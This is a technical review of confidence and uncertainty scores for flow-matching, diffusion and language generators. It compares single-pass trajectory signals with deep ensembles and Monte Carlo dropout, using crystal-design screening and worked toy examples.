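# Single-pass confidence scores for generative models, compared with ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

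## How generative models make an output, and what a confidence score adds

A generative model is a neural network that learns from a collection of examples and then produces new items of the same kind, such as images, crystals or text. Its outputs vary in quality, and an ordinary model returns them without marking which are good. A confidence score is a number given to each output, meant to rank it by how far a user can rely on it. Many researchers use uncertainty scores instead, where high uncertainty means low confidence.

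In crystal design, for example, a confidence score is useful because candidates are much easier to generate than to check. *Introducing physics-informed generative models for targeting structural novelty* (2025) works with batches of 10,000 candidates. The usual check is density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical simulation that calculates a material's energy, followed by synthesis in a laboratory. Validating a single candidate can take days of computing or weeks of lab work, according to *Flowing with Confidence* (de Kruiff, Coscia and colleagues, 2026).

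Most generated candidates are not useful. *LeMat-GenBench* (Betala, Gleason and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 crystal generators, nearly all of them on 2,500 structures each, and counted the structures that were stable, distinct from one another and absent from a database of about five million. The best model produced 22 such structures out of 2,500, which is under 1%, so a chemist who picked from its output at random would check about 114 crystals for each one that qualified. If the chemist also accepts crystals slightly above the stability threshold, the best rate rises to about 16%, and about five out of six checks would still fail.

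The output doesn't show which crystals to check first. That is fine for a benchmark, and *DynaCrys* (2026) deliberately took its 2,000 candidates for DFT in random order. But a chemist with a budget for fifty simulations wants the candidates ranked.

A machine-learned energy model can rank the crystals with little compute, but it only roughly matches DFT. It also can't rank photographs or paragraphs, which have no energy to compute. A score from the generator itself would not require a separate evaluator.

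### Flow matching

Flow matching is a way of turning random noise into data. The recipe is short enough that Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, fit a working version on about a page of code. It treats every item as a long list of numbers (a color image of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 of them), and training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a real item $x_1$ from the training data, and a list of random Gaussian numbers $x_0$ of the same length. The random list is the seed.
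2. Pick a time $t$ between 0 and 1 and mix the two along a straight line: $x_t = t x_1 + (1-t) x_0$. At $t=0$ the mix is pure noise, and at $t=1$ it is the real item.
3. Give the network only $x_t$ and $t$, and have it predict the velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which the mix moves as $t$ grows. On a straight line the right answer is $x_1 - x_0$.
4. Adjust the network's weights to shrink the squared error $\|v(x_t,t) - (x_1 - x_0)\|^2$.

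The resulting function $v$ is called the velocity field. To generate a new output, the user draws a new seed and follows the field in small steps, $x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Delta t \, v(x_t,t)$, until $t$ reaches 1. The sequence of states is called the trajectory. The seed is the only source of randomness, so the same model with the same seed and the same steps always gives the same output.

There is a catch in step 3. The network never sees which real item the mix came from, and many items could have led to the same $x_t$. Under squared error, the best prediction in that situation is the mean. So the learned velocity is an average over all the data points still reachable from the current state, with more weight on the likelier ones. Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, write this average out for a finite training set $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$:

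$$v^*(x,t) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, \frac{x^{(i)} - x}{1-t}$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, and each is proportional to $\exp\left(-\|x - t x^{(i)}\|^2 / 2(1-t)^2\right)$.

Suppose each item is a single number and the training set contains only −1 and +1. Halfway through, at $t=0.5$, a trajectory is at 0.2. The formula gives +1 a weight of 0.69 and −1 a weight of 0.31, so the average destination is 0.38 and the velocity is 0.36. No training item lies at 0.38, yet a model trained on a single item at 0.38 would produce the same velocity at that point. The velocity alone therefore doesn't show whether the possible destinations are close together or far apart, and much of the work on confidence scores amounts to recovering that information.

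With real images, the averaging phase is short. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Bertrand and colleagues found that the exact velocity already points almost entirely at one training image before $t=0.2$. A model that followed the formula exactly could only reproduce its training images. New images appear because the network fits the formula imperfectly. A confidence score therefore can't simply count a departure from the exact training-set average as a fault, since everything original in the output depends on such departures.

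The Jacobian and the divergence describe how the velocity field changes around a state. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each velocity component with respect to each number in the state. The divergence is the sum of the Jacobian's diagonal. Nearby trajectories spread apart where it is positive and converge where it is negative. In the two-item case, both equal the slope of the velocity. At $t=0.5$, this slope is +2 at the point 0, where paths separate toward −1 and +1, and about −1.7 at the point 1, where they converge. For a 3,072-number image, the Jacobian has more than nine million entries, so practical methods estimate the parts they need.

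### Diffusion, one-step generators and text

Diffusion models are related to flow matching and came first. In training, the network receives a real item with Gaussian noise added and predicts the noise. Generation starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, in many versions adding a little fresh randomness at each step. For confidence scores, the two kinds of model differ mostly in notation. *Learning Anisotropic Prediction Targets for Flow Models* (2026) shows that, at any time strictly between 0 and 1, a linear formula converts a prediction of the noise or of the clean item into a velocity. With the straight-line mix, a predicted noise $\hat{x}_0$ gives the velocity $(x_t - \hat{x}_0)/t$. The random steps are also optional, since *Diffusion Models* (2025) derives a deterministic flow that has the same distribution of states at every time as the random process. Uncertainty methods built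 for diffusion can therefore be adapted to flow matching, and *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (Lao Beyer and Karaman, 2026) does this for three of them. Many diffusion papers reverse the direction of time, with the noise at $t=1$.

One-step generators turn the seed into the finished output in a single run of the network. The one in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) beats most diffusion models that take up to 250 steps. Because one-step generators produce no intermediate states, a score that depends on how a signal changes along the trajectory cannot be computed for them.

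A language model instead splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It then draws one, appends it and repeats, so randomness enters at every token. Some of the generators that Betala and colleagues tested use this method to write a crystal as a text file. One produced physically valid structures 84% of the time, and a related model only 15%. The relevant difference for confidence is that a language model already computes probabilities as it generates, while a flow model returns only a velocity. But each probability is for the next token given the text so far, so a false sentence can consist entirely of likely words.

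### One pass against several

For classifiers, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, use "single-pass" for methods that compute uncertainty analytically from one deterministic run of the network. A flow or diffusion model needs many runs to make even one output, so for these models single-pass means one trajectory, the full sequence of runs that produces an output. For a language model, it means one generated text. A trajectory usually takes tens of network evaluations and sometimes hundreds. Lao Beyer and Karaman's image models take 50 steps with a solver that runs the network twice per step, or about 100 evaluations. In *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (2026), the image model DiT-XL/2 takes 250 steps, and guidance doubles the evaluations to 500 because it runs the network both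 with and without the requested class and exaggerates the difference. A single-pass score uses only the trajectory already needed to make the output. Some of these scores also require derivative computations, which are counted separately.

The established alternatives generate the output several times and compare the results. A deep ensemble consists of $k$ networks of the same design, each trained from different random initial weights. Each network generates an output from the same seed or prompt, and the spread of the $k$ outputs serves as the uncertainty estimate.

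Monte Carlo dropout runs a single trained network $k$ times, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off. As with ensembles, the spread of the $k$ outputs serves as the uncertainty estimate.

With $k=5$, the value that de Kruiff and colleagues use, ensembles and dropout both need five trajectories per output, but an ensemble needs five training runs and dropout needs one. They judged both methods too computationally demanding to run on crystals, so they did not compare their score with either in the application where the case for a low-compute score is strongest.

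Besides saving computation, they argue that an ensemble's spread measures disagreement between models, while a quantity computed from one run of one model is a within-model signal, and the two need not track the same thing. Five networks trained on the same flawed data may well agree on the same bad crystal. But Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard for classifiers, so a replacement that uses less computation needs evidence to support it.

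### What people want from a score

The chemist with 2,500 crystals needs to decide what order to check them in. Only the ranking matters for this, so doubling every score would change nothing. Choosing which property to rank by is a separate decision. Datta (2026), in *Physics-Informed and Knowledge-Driven Generative AI for Autonomous Discovery*, points out that a crystal can have a plausible structure and still conduct ions too poorly for a battery, so ranking by stability may not put the most useful crystals first.

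Someone deciding whether to act on one output needs a calibrated probability, meaning that about 80% of the outputs given an 80% chance of being good turn out to be good. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a wrong answer given with 95% confidence creates false assurance and may go unquestioned. A score can rank every good output above every bad one and still be poorly calibrated, for example by assigning 0.98 to every good crystal and 0.97 to every bad one.

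A confidence score designed for one purpose may not suit another. An illustrator trying to find the fault in a picture with a fine background and a six-fingered hand needs a map of uncertainty rather than a single number. Lao Beyer and Karaman compute an uncertainty for each element of the image. To rank whole images, they combine these values into one score by averaging only the most uncertain 10% of elements, so that large, easy backgrounds don't dominate the result.

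### The measures

Several common measures score a whole set of images. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is the distance between the distributions of features that a fixed image-recognition network, Inception, extracts from real and generated images. A lower FID is better. On the standard ImageNet test, DiT-XL/2 gets 2.27 and the one-step model in *CrossFlow* (2026) gets 1.62. Precision is the share of generated images that look real, and recall is the share of the real variety that the generator covers. Measured against a collection of dog photographs, a generator that draws only flawless golden retrievers has high precision and low recall.

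FID can be misleading. Bertrand and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 images, and it got a low FID on test data while copying its training set. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) describes a model that scores better than real photographs in the Inception feature space by exploiting that one space. Some newer work, such as *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026), averages over the feature spaces of several networks to get a more robust score. None of these measures rates an individual image, so FID can test a confidence score only indirectly, by comparing sets of images chosen with and without it.

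AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the score identifies individual bad outputs. To calculate it, we rank the outputs from most to least uncertain and flag them in that order. Precision and recall have slightly different meanings here. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are bad, and recall is the share of bad outputs that have been flagged. If 2 of 10 outputs are bad and they rank first and third, precision is 1 after the first output and 2/3 after the third, so the area is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1.

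A random order gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of the target class, here 0.2. In de Kruiff and colleagues' experiments, this chance level is 0.06 on a toy problem, where the target is points that land outside the right squares of a checkerboard, and 0.03 on crystals, where the target is structures close to stability. An AUPRC of 0.06 is therefore no better than chance on the toy problem, but twice as good as chance on crystals.

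Spearman rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 when they match, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. *Quantitative Assessment of Crystal Structure Prediction* (2026) compares rankings from DFT with rankings from faster energy models that a chemist might use in its place. For one compound, lithium niobate, a group of these models ranked the predictions of seven methods in the same order as DFT, a correlation of 1. After the atoms settled into lower-energy positions in the simulations, the correlation was 0.21.

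## Deciding what the score should measure

A chemist who can run only fifty simulations wants to know which crystals will fail, but most confidence scores measure something else. Ensembles and dropout measure disagreement between models. Many single-pass scores measure endpoint variance, or something close to it. Endpoint variance is how spread out the possible final outputs still are partway through a trajectory. Both disagreement and endpoint variance can be high for a good output and low for a bad one, and a dataset with only two values is enough to show why.

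### One model at a fork

Suppose again that each item is a single number, −1 or +1, now with equal probability. (All figures for this two-point example are the author's own calculations.) For a trajectory at state $x$ and time $t$, averaging over the two possible destinations gives a mean endpoint of

$$m(x,t) = \tanh\left(\frac{t x}{(1-t)^2}\right).$$

Every endpoint is −1 or +1, so its square is always 1 and the endpoint variance is $1 - m(x,t)^2$. At $t=0.5$ the variance is 1.00 at $x=0$, 0.42 at $x=0.5$ and 0.07 at $x=1$. It is highest at $x=0$ because both endpoints are equally likely from there, and a small push either way decides which one is reached.

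At the state 0.2, the velocity is the same for the two-point data as for a single item at 0.38, but the endpoint variance is 0.86 for the two-point data and 0 for the single item. Because the velocity at a state doesn't determine the variance, *Posterior Flow Matching* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to output both. *Uncertainty in a Single Pass* (2026) instead computes the variance from the Jacobian of the trained velocity field, which equals the variance up to a known time-dependent scaling.

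Endpoint variance describes one state on one trajectory, while the variety of a model's outputs is measured over many seeds. In the two-point example, half of all seeds end at each number and the variance over seeds is 1. This value is the same for every output, so it can't rank them. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that generate actions, where drawing many samples measures the overall diversity of possible actions and the divergence measures the ambiguity at one intermediate state.

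Suppose a model has learned the exact velocity and starts from the seed 0.01. Halfway through, the trajectory is still within 0.01 of the fork, and the endpoint variance is 1.00. It finishes at +1, a valid output. From the seed 2, the same model has an endpoint variance of about 0.02 at the halfway point and also finishes at +1. A chemist who ranked by endpoint variance would trust the second output and reject the first, even though they are identical.

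Perfect models also never disagree, because flow matching has a single best velocity field, and any two models that reach it follow the same trajectory from the same seed. Real image models come fairly close to this. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) reports that diffusion models trained independently on CIFAR-10 turn the same seed into nearly indistinguishable images. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) compares seven models and finds that the similarity persists across architectures, training procedures and samplers. Agreement between such models is therefore normal, and it is weak evidence that a particular image is good.

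### Splitting the spread in two

Much of the literature describes these quantities with the law of total covariance. Let $y$ be whatever the model predicts, and let $\theta$ be the network's weights, which vary over the models that are plausible given the training data. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Cov}(y \mid \theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \theta])}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

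The aleatoric term is the average variability within each model, which would remain if we knew which model was right. The epistemic term is the variability of the models' mean predictions, which comes from not knowing which model is right. When $y$ is a single number, covariance is variance. For an ensemble, Gillis and Trappenberg write the split as the mean of the members' variances plus the variance of their means.

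To apply this to the fork, suppose five models have learned that +1 makes up 55%, 53%, 51%, 48% and 46% of the data, when the true share is 50%. At state 0 halfway through, their mean endpoints are 0.10, 0.06, 0.02, −0.04 and −0.08. The aleatoric term is 0.996 and the epistemic term is 0.004, so the five models hardly differ by this measure.

But when all five models run to the end from the seed 0.01, three finish at +1 and two at −1. The standard deviation is 0.98, the largest that five outputs at −1 or +1 can have. Each model is deterministic once the seed is fixed, so the aleatoric term is now zero and the formula attributes all the variance to the epistemic term. The models are the same as before, but their trajectories have amplified a small difference in the learned proportions into opposite outputs, all of which are valid.

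The words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" therefore mean little until $y$ is defined. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Gupta, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) applies the law to one denoising step. Its aleatoric term is the fresh noise that the sampler adds at that step. The noise schedule sets the size of this noise in advance, so the term does not reflect whether the data allow several different outcomes. Gillis and Trappenberg warn more generally that the split is a modeling convention, and that the same variability can move from one category to the other when the model class or the input features change.

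Researchers disagree about what counts as high epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, considers a case where only two candidate models remain and they are certain of opposite answers. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the models, but close to zero if it shrinks with the set of plausible models. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers are using two concepts where they need many, and it starts from the decision that the uncertainty should inform.

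For a user who wants to discard bad outputs, work on prediction suggests using both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, note that selective prediction, where a model declines to answer when it is unsure, benefits from using total uncertainty rather than the epistemic part alone. This makes sense when there is one right answer. If two labels are equally likely, a classifier will be wrong half the time even if it has learned the probabilities exactly.

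For a generator, however, either side of the coin is a valid output, so high aleatoric uncertainty is no reason to discard anything. It does matter when the user wants one particular item, as in restoring a damaged photograph, where two equally likely faces can mean an even chance of restoring the wrong one. If the training data are good, a perfect generator makes no bad outputs, so every bad output comes from some error in the model. In that sense the user needs the epistemic part. But the epistemic term in the formula counts harmless differences between models, as in the five-model example, and misses any error the models share.

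### The case for within-model signals

The argument for reading a signal from one model is that a network is most likely to go wrong at forks. de Kruiff and colleagues reason that the exact velocity at a fork changes sharply with small changes in the state, so a network of limited size, trained on limited data, will fit it worst there. In support, they find that their score correlates with the magnitude of the velocity field's divergence.

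The two-point example shows how such an error arises. The slope of the mean endpoint at the fork is $t/(1-t)^2$, which is 2 halfway through, 90 at $t=0.9$ and 2,450 at $t=0.98$. Networks tend to learn smoother functions than that. Suppose the slope of a trained network can't exceed 10, so that late in the run its mean endpoint is $\tanh(10x)$. With 50 steps, the last one starts at $t=0.98$ and lands exactly on the network's mean endpoint. A trajectory still at 0.01 should jump to +1.00, but this network sends it to 0.10, far from either data point. The smoothing is harmless except close to the fork, so a trajectory at 0.5 still lands at +1.00 to two decimals.

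In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. They drew 100 million samples, and some fell in the gaps between clusters, where there was practically no data. They traced these samples to the model having learned a function that is smooth where the exact function jumps. They also trained a model on small pictures in which a triangle, a square and a pentagon each appear at most once, and some of the generated pictures contained the same shape twice.

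At every step of a run, a diffusion model's noise prediction implies an estimate of the finished item. Aithal and colleagues found that for the bad outputs, this estimate kept changing until late in the run, and they used its variance across the time steps of a single run as a score. On their synthetic datasets, they could remove over 95% of the bad outputs while keeping 96% of the valid ones. This is good evidence that a single run can carry information about quality, though these datasets have unusually clean gaps between valid items.

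A within-model signal only marks places where errors are likely. It can't distinguish a fork that the network handled well from one that it smoothed over, which is why the perfect model's valid output got the worst possible endpoint variance. It also doesn't help with errors that the model has learned as normal. In *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate these errors from outputs that are improbable under the model. A ball that suddenly teleports may be an accident in a model that gives continuous motion a high probability, while a ball that bounces higher each time may be a likely output of the model. They argue that within-model signals address only the teleporting ball, and that the bouncing one needs an outside check on the physics.

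Zheng and colleagues tested such signals both for steering a video model during generation and for scoring finished videos. On Physics-IQ, a test of whether generated videos follow physical laws, steering the model Wan2.2 with its own signal raised its score from 26.3 to 27.9. Guidance from an external model alone left the score almost unchanged, and combining the two raised it to 28.4. The model's own signal could therefore reduce some errors, but the scores remained low on a scale that runs to 100. To score a finished video, they ran it back to noise through the velocity field and used the divergence along the way to estimate its likelihood under the model. This score helped select more physically plausible videos and outperformed the scoring methods they compared it with. But it would still favor the bouncing ball if the model assigns that motion a high likelihood.

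### The case for disagreement

Unlike endpoint variance, disagreement between models goes to zero when there is nothing left to learn. At the fork, endpoint variance stays at 1 however much data the model has seen, because both −1 and +1 are possible outcomes. If several models all fit the data and still differ, the data don't determine the answer. Gupta and colleagues take the view that only variation over plausible models reflects missing knowledge, so their estimator FLARE tracks the effect of uncertain weights while holding the sampler's noise fixed.

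Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, base an image score on the same idea. They draw several plausible sets of weights, generate an image from the same seed with each, and measure how much the images differ. Seeds whose images differ widely tend to give poor images, and the score identifies poor images better than two earlier uncertainty scores. One of those earlier scores is a within-model signal that measures how sensitive a model's intermediate predictions are to small random perturbations.

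This comparison changes two things at once, so disagreement may not explain the better result. Jazbec and colleagues compare images by the features that a pretrained image encoder extracts, while both earlier scores work on raw pixels. When they computed their own score on pixels, it was uninformative too. What the score compares may have mattered more than whether it uses one model or several.

The bigger problem is that disagreement can vanish while the error remains. If five networks have the same limit on slope as in the smoothing example, each will send the state 0.01 to about 0.10, so they will agree almost perfectly on a bad output. This is plausible because all members of an ensemble often share the causes of smoothing. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models on three clusters of numbers.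 With stronger regularization, which penalizes large weights, the learned function became smoother and more samples fell between the clusters. Shrinking the training set had the same effect.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate the problem for ordinary regression, using a curve that oscillates rapidly in one region with almost no noise. Regularization kept every member of a deep ensemble from following the oscillations, so the members made similar errors and the epistemic estimate was low. The aleatoric estimate was too high because each network had fitted its own systematic error as noise in the data.

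Jiménez and colleagues also show that an ensemble misses part of the uncertainty even without a shared error. Its members all train on the same dataset, so their spread doesn't measure how the predictions would change with a different sample of data. To measure the full spread, the researchers drew 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each. The spread within a standard ten-member ensemble was smaller than this full spread. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds.

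Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example where successful training makes an ensemble's members agree even though epistemic uncertainty remains high. All the training data come from one situation, where the labels are coin flips. The networks must then predict labels in another situation, where a hidden switch largely determines the label. The data contain no information about the switch, so the best prediction is an even split, and every well-trained network converges on it. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. To represent the missing knowledge, half of an ensemble's members would have had to make the predictions that fit one position of the switch, and half those that fit the other.

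When many solutions fit the data, an ensemble can overstate the uncertainty. Young proves that for linear models with more weights than data points, the spread of the ensemble's predictions depends on the scale of the random initial weights, which the programmer picks. Doubling that scale quadruples the variance, even if the data stay the same.

Young's example also complicates the usual advice to collect more data when epistemic uncertainty is high. More data from the coin-flip situation would never reveal the switch, but a single observation from the other situation would reveal it if the switch were noiseless. Similarly, a chemist whose crystal generator was trained only on oxides might learn more from a few nitrides than from another thousand oxides.

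The two camps are also less distinct than they sound. De Kruiff and colleagues describe their score as a within-model signal, but they compute it by placing a learned probability distribution over the network's weights. Under the law of total covariance, variance that comes from uncertain weights belongs in the epistemic term, together with disagreement. Their score differs in that they follow one average trajectory and record the variance of the velocity along it, so small differences between models don't grow into opposite outputs. That avoids the false alarm from the five models, but it doesn't guarantee that the recorded variance is high where outputs are bad.

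Since neither kind of signal measures quality, the choice depends on what the user means to do with it.

| Purpose | Quantity to use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Discard bad outputs, with some checked examples available | Chance of failure, estimated from the checked examples and any useful signals | New outputs may differ from the checked ones |
| Rank outputs without checked examples | Disagreement or a within-model signal | Valid outputs near a fork can score badly |
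| Decide what training data to collect | Disagreement between plausible models | Models that hedge in the same way show none |
| Choose when to edit an output or take smaller steps | Endpoint variance or divergence along the trajectory | A peak marks a choice, which need not be an error |
| Describe the variety of possible outputs | Spread over many seeds | It gives no ranking of individual outputs |
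| Catch errors that the model has learned as normal | An outside check, such as DFT for crystals | The check has errors and costs of its own |

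## Computing disagreement with ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both supply $k$ versions of a generator, and the procedure for scoring an output by their disagreement is the same:

1. Draw a seed $x_0$.
2. Run each version from that seed to the end, with the same solver and the same steps. This gives $k$ finished outputs $y_1, \dots, y_k$.
3. Convert each output into a list of features $\phi(y_j)$, or keep its raw numbers.
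4. Compute how far the results lie from their mean $\bar\phi$:

$$U(x_0) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \|\phi(y_j) - \bar\phi\|^2$$

The recipe leaves several choices open, and some of them can ruin the score.

### What counts as the same seed

Fixing the seed is enough for a deterministic sampler, but not for the many diffusion samplers that inject fresh noise at every step. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) tested which noise matters in face generators that take 250 steps. They compared images by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.91 when two runs shared the injected noise, even across separately trained models, and 0.02 when they didn't. The starting noise hardly mattered. With the injected noise shared, similarity was 0.93 for the same start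 and 0.89 for different starts.

When a sampler adds noise at every step, a user who fixes only the starting noise measures the variety of faces the models can produce. To measure how much the models disagree, the user has to give them all the same noise at every step.

### Pixels or features

Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two pictures differ meaningfully. If a striped shirt moves sideways by one stripe, its black and white pixels swap, but a person sees the same shirt. Raw coordinates have a similar problem for crystals, because rotating a crystal changes its coordinates but none of its properties. This may be part of why Jazbec and colleagues found their score uninformative on pixels but useful on an image encoder's features.

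Comparing features can also miss errors, so the encoder has to be sensitive to the ones the user wants to catch. An encoder that responds to "hand" regardless of the number of fingers would put a five-fingered and a six-fingered hand at almost the same point, and the score would miss a fault that an illustrator cares about.

### How many versions

People commonly use five versions, mostly to limit computation, but five is a small sample for estimating spread. If the outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, a standard deviation computed from $k$ values has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(k-1)}$. That is 35% for $k=5$ and 16% for $k=20$, and reaching 10% takes 51 versions. With five, a measured spread of 1 is compatible with a true spread anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.9.

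This noise can put two outputs in the wrong order when ranking them. If one output's true spread is twice the other's, five independent runs of each give the right order about 90% of the time, but this falls to about 63% if the spread is only 20% larger. These figures assume each output is a single number. Averaging over the thousands of pixels or features in an image reduces the error, though by less than their count suggests because they are correlated.

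The Gaussian assumption fails worst when plausible models split between two distinct outputs for the same seed. Suppose one in ten plausible models would map a seed to −1 and the rest would map it to +1. Five models drawn at random would all give the same output 59% of the time, and in those cases the measured spread would be exactly zero.

### Holding the dropout mask or redrawing it

Unlike ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout requires choosing how often to draw a new mask, which is the list of units that are switched off. Ordinary dropout code draws one at every network evaluation, so a trajectory of 50 evaluations would use 50 different masks. The alternative is to draw one mask per trajectory and keep it to the end.

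The usual justification for Monte Carlo dropout favors keeping the same mask throughout a trajectory. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) explains that each mask amounts to drawing one set of weights from a distribution over plausible weights. A trajectory therefore comes from a single plausible model, as it does in an ensemble, only if it uses one mask throughout instead of 50.

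Redrawing the mask at each step also makes the score depend on the number of steps. Suppose each mask shifts the velocity by a constant amount, with standard deviation $s$ across masks, and that differences neither grow nor shrink along the way. If one mask is held from $t=0$ to $t=1$, the final output shifts with standard deviation $s$. If the mask is redrawn at each of 50 steps, the shifts mostly cancel and the standard deviation falls to $s/\sqrt{50}$, or about $0.14s$. With 200 steps it falls to about $0.07s$, so the reported uncertainty halves even though the model is the same.

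### DECU: an ensemble that varies only the label

Training several image generators from scratch takes a lot of compute. *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks* (Berry, Brando and Meger, 2024) introduces DECU, a method that instead starts from a pretrained diffusion model that generates images from class labels. The five ensemble members share nearly all of this model, but each has its own label embedding, the component that turns a label such as "bullfrog" into numbers for the network. This left 512,000 parameters to train instead of 456 million and cut training time by 87%.

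Berry and colleagues restricted the training images for some ImageNet classes so that the ensemble members would learn those classes badly. Each member trained on one image per class for 100 of the 1,000 classes, ten per class for another 100, a hundred per class for another 100, and all of the roughly 1,300 per class for the other 700. Each member got its own random selection.

For the score, one member runs the trajectory up to a branching point, and all five then continue from the same state. Let $\mu_i$ be the prediction of member $i$ one step later. The uncertainty is

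$$\hat I = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \ln\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{-\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}\right).$$

This is 0 if all five predictions coincide, 0.67 if they form two distant groups of three and two, and reaches its maximum of $\ln 5$, or about 1.61, if all five are far apart. Once the members have run separately for a while, their states are so far apart that every image gets about 1.61. Berry and colleagues therefore measured right after branching, and they branched with only 5 of the 1,000 noise levels left.

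The uncertainty, averaged over eight seeds per class, was higher for classes with fewer training images. The ensemble members' finished images also differed more for these classes. When the members ran separately from pure noise, the structural similarity of their images (1 for identical images) averaged 0.36 for classes with one training image and 0.51 for classes with the full set.

That is decent evidence that DECU detects badly learned labels, but it is little evidence about individual outputs. The five members share the network that draws the picture, so they all share any error in that network. The score also comes from the last step of a shared trajectory, when the layout is already settled, and averaging it over eight seeds removes the differences between pictures. A user could find out from the score that the model has barely learned what a cleaver looks like, but would need a different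 score to find the worst of a hundred cleaver pictures.

### An ensemble doesn't give a better image

With classifiers, averaging an ensemble's predictions usually improves accuracy, and the spread of those predictions measures disagreement. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, tested whether ensembles also make diffusion models more accurate. (The "scores" in the title are the gradients that a diffusion model learns, a rescaled form of its noise prediction.) They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and four on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, and combined the predictions within each group at every step of generation.

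| | CIFAR-10 training loss | CIFAR-10 FID | FFHQ FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, average | 0.0284 | 4.79 | 24.20 |
| Single model, best | 0.0282 | 4.65 | 21.7 |
| Averaged predictions | 0.0280 | 4.98 | 23.44 |
| One model picked at random for each image | not applicable | 4.93 | 20.36 |

Averaging lowered the loss but didn't reliably improve the images. On CIFAR-10, the averaged model had a worse FID than even the weakest single network. On FFHQ, it beat the average single network but not the best one. The lowest FID on FFHQ came from picking one network at random to generate each image, which isn't really an ensemble. Users who run five trajectories should therefore expect only a confidence score from the extra compute.

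The loss column also gives a rough measure of disagreement. For squared error, the loss of the averaged prediction equals the members' average loss minus their variance around the mean. The drop from 0.0284 to 0.0280 therefore suggests that the variance among the five networks at a typical step is about 1.4% of the loss. This estimate is crude because the measurements vary by 0.0005. A figure of 1.4% means that the networks are close to being the same function, but they may still have substantial error, since most of the loss is unavoidable even for a perfect model.

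Small differences can still add up over a trajectory. When Razafindralambo and colleagues averaged the finished FFHQ faces that the four networks made from the same seed, the FID was 58.31 even with a deterministic sampler. Averaging identical faces would not have worsened the FID, so the networks must have produced visibly different ones.

### Why separately trained models agree

Most of the evidence, however, shows strong similarity. *The Journey, Not the Destination* also reports it for several checkpoints of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, found it even between networks trained on two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 faces. From the same seed, the networks generated similar faces, which were closer to each other than to the nearest training photograph, so copying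 can't explain the similarity.

Their explanation is that much of each generated picture depends only on the mean and covariance of the data, which are nearly the same in any two large samples. A formula that uses only the mean and covariance produces blurry versions of the faces the networks generate.

A one-dimensional example shows how this affects disagreement. If the data are Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the exact flow turns a seed $z$ into $\mu + \sigma z$. Suppose each model is given $\mu$ and estimates $\sigma$ from its own $n$ training items. The estimates vary by about $\sigma/\sqrt{2n}$, which is 5% of $\sigma$ for $n=200$. Outputs from the seed 1 then vary by $0.05\sigma$ between models, and outputs from the seed 2 by $0.10\sigma$. The disagreement depends on the seed's distance from zero and on the amount of data, but not on the quality of the output.

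For images, Wang and colleagues derived the corresponding result that disagreement is largest for seeds that point along the directions in which the data vary most, and that it shrinks as the dataset grows. They used this result to predict the disagreement for 1,000 seeds from the data's covariance and the size of the training set, without running a network. The Spearman correlation with the actual difference between two trained networks was 0.33. The actual differences were much larger than predicted, so the formula misses a lot. But it can predict part of an ensemble's ranking without a network, and a disagreement score that doesn't outperform it doesn't justify computing five trajectories.

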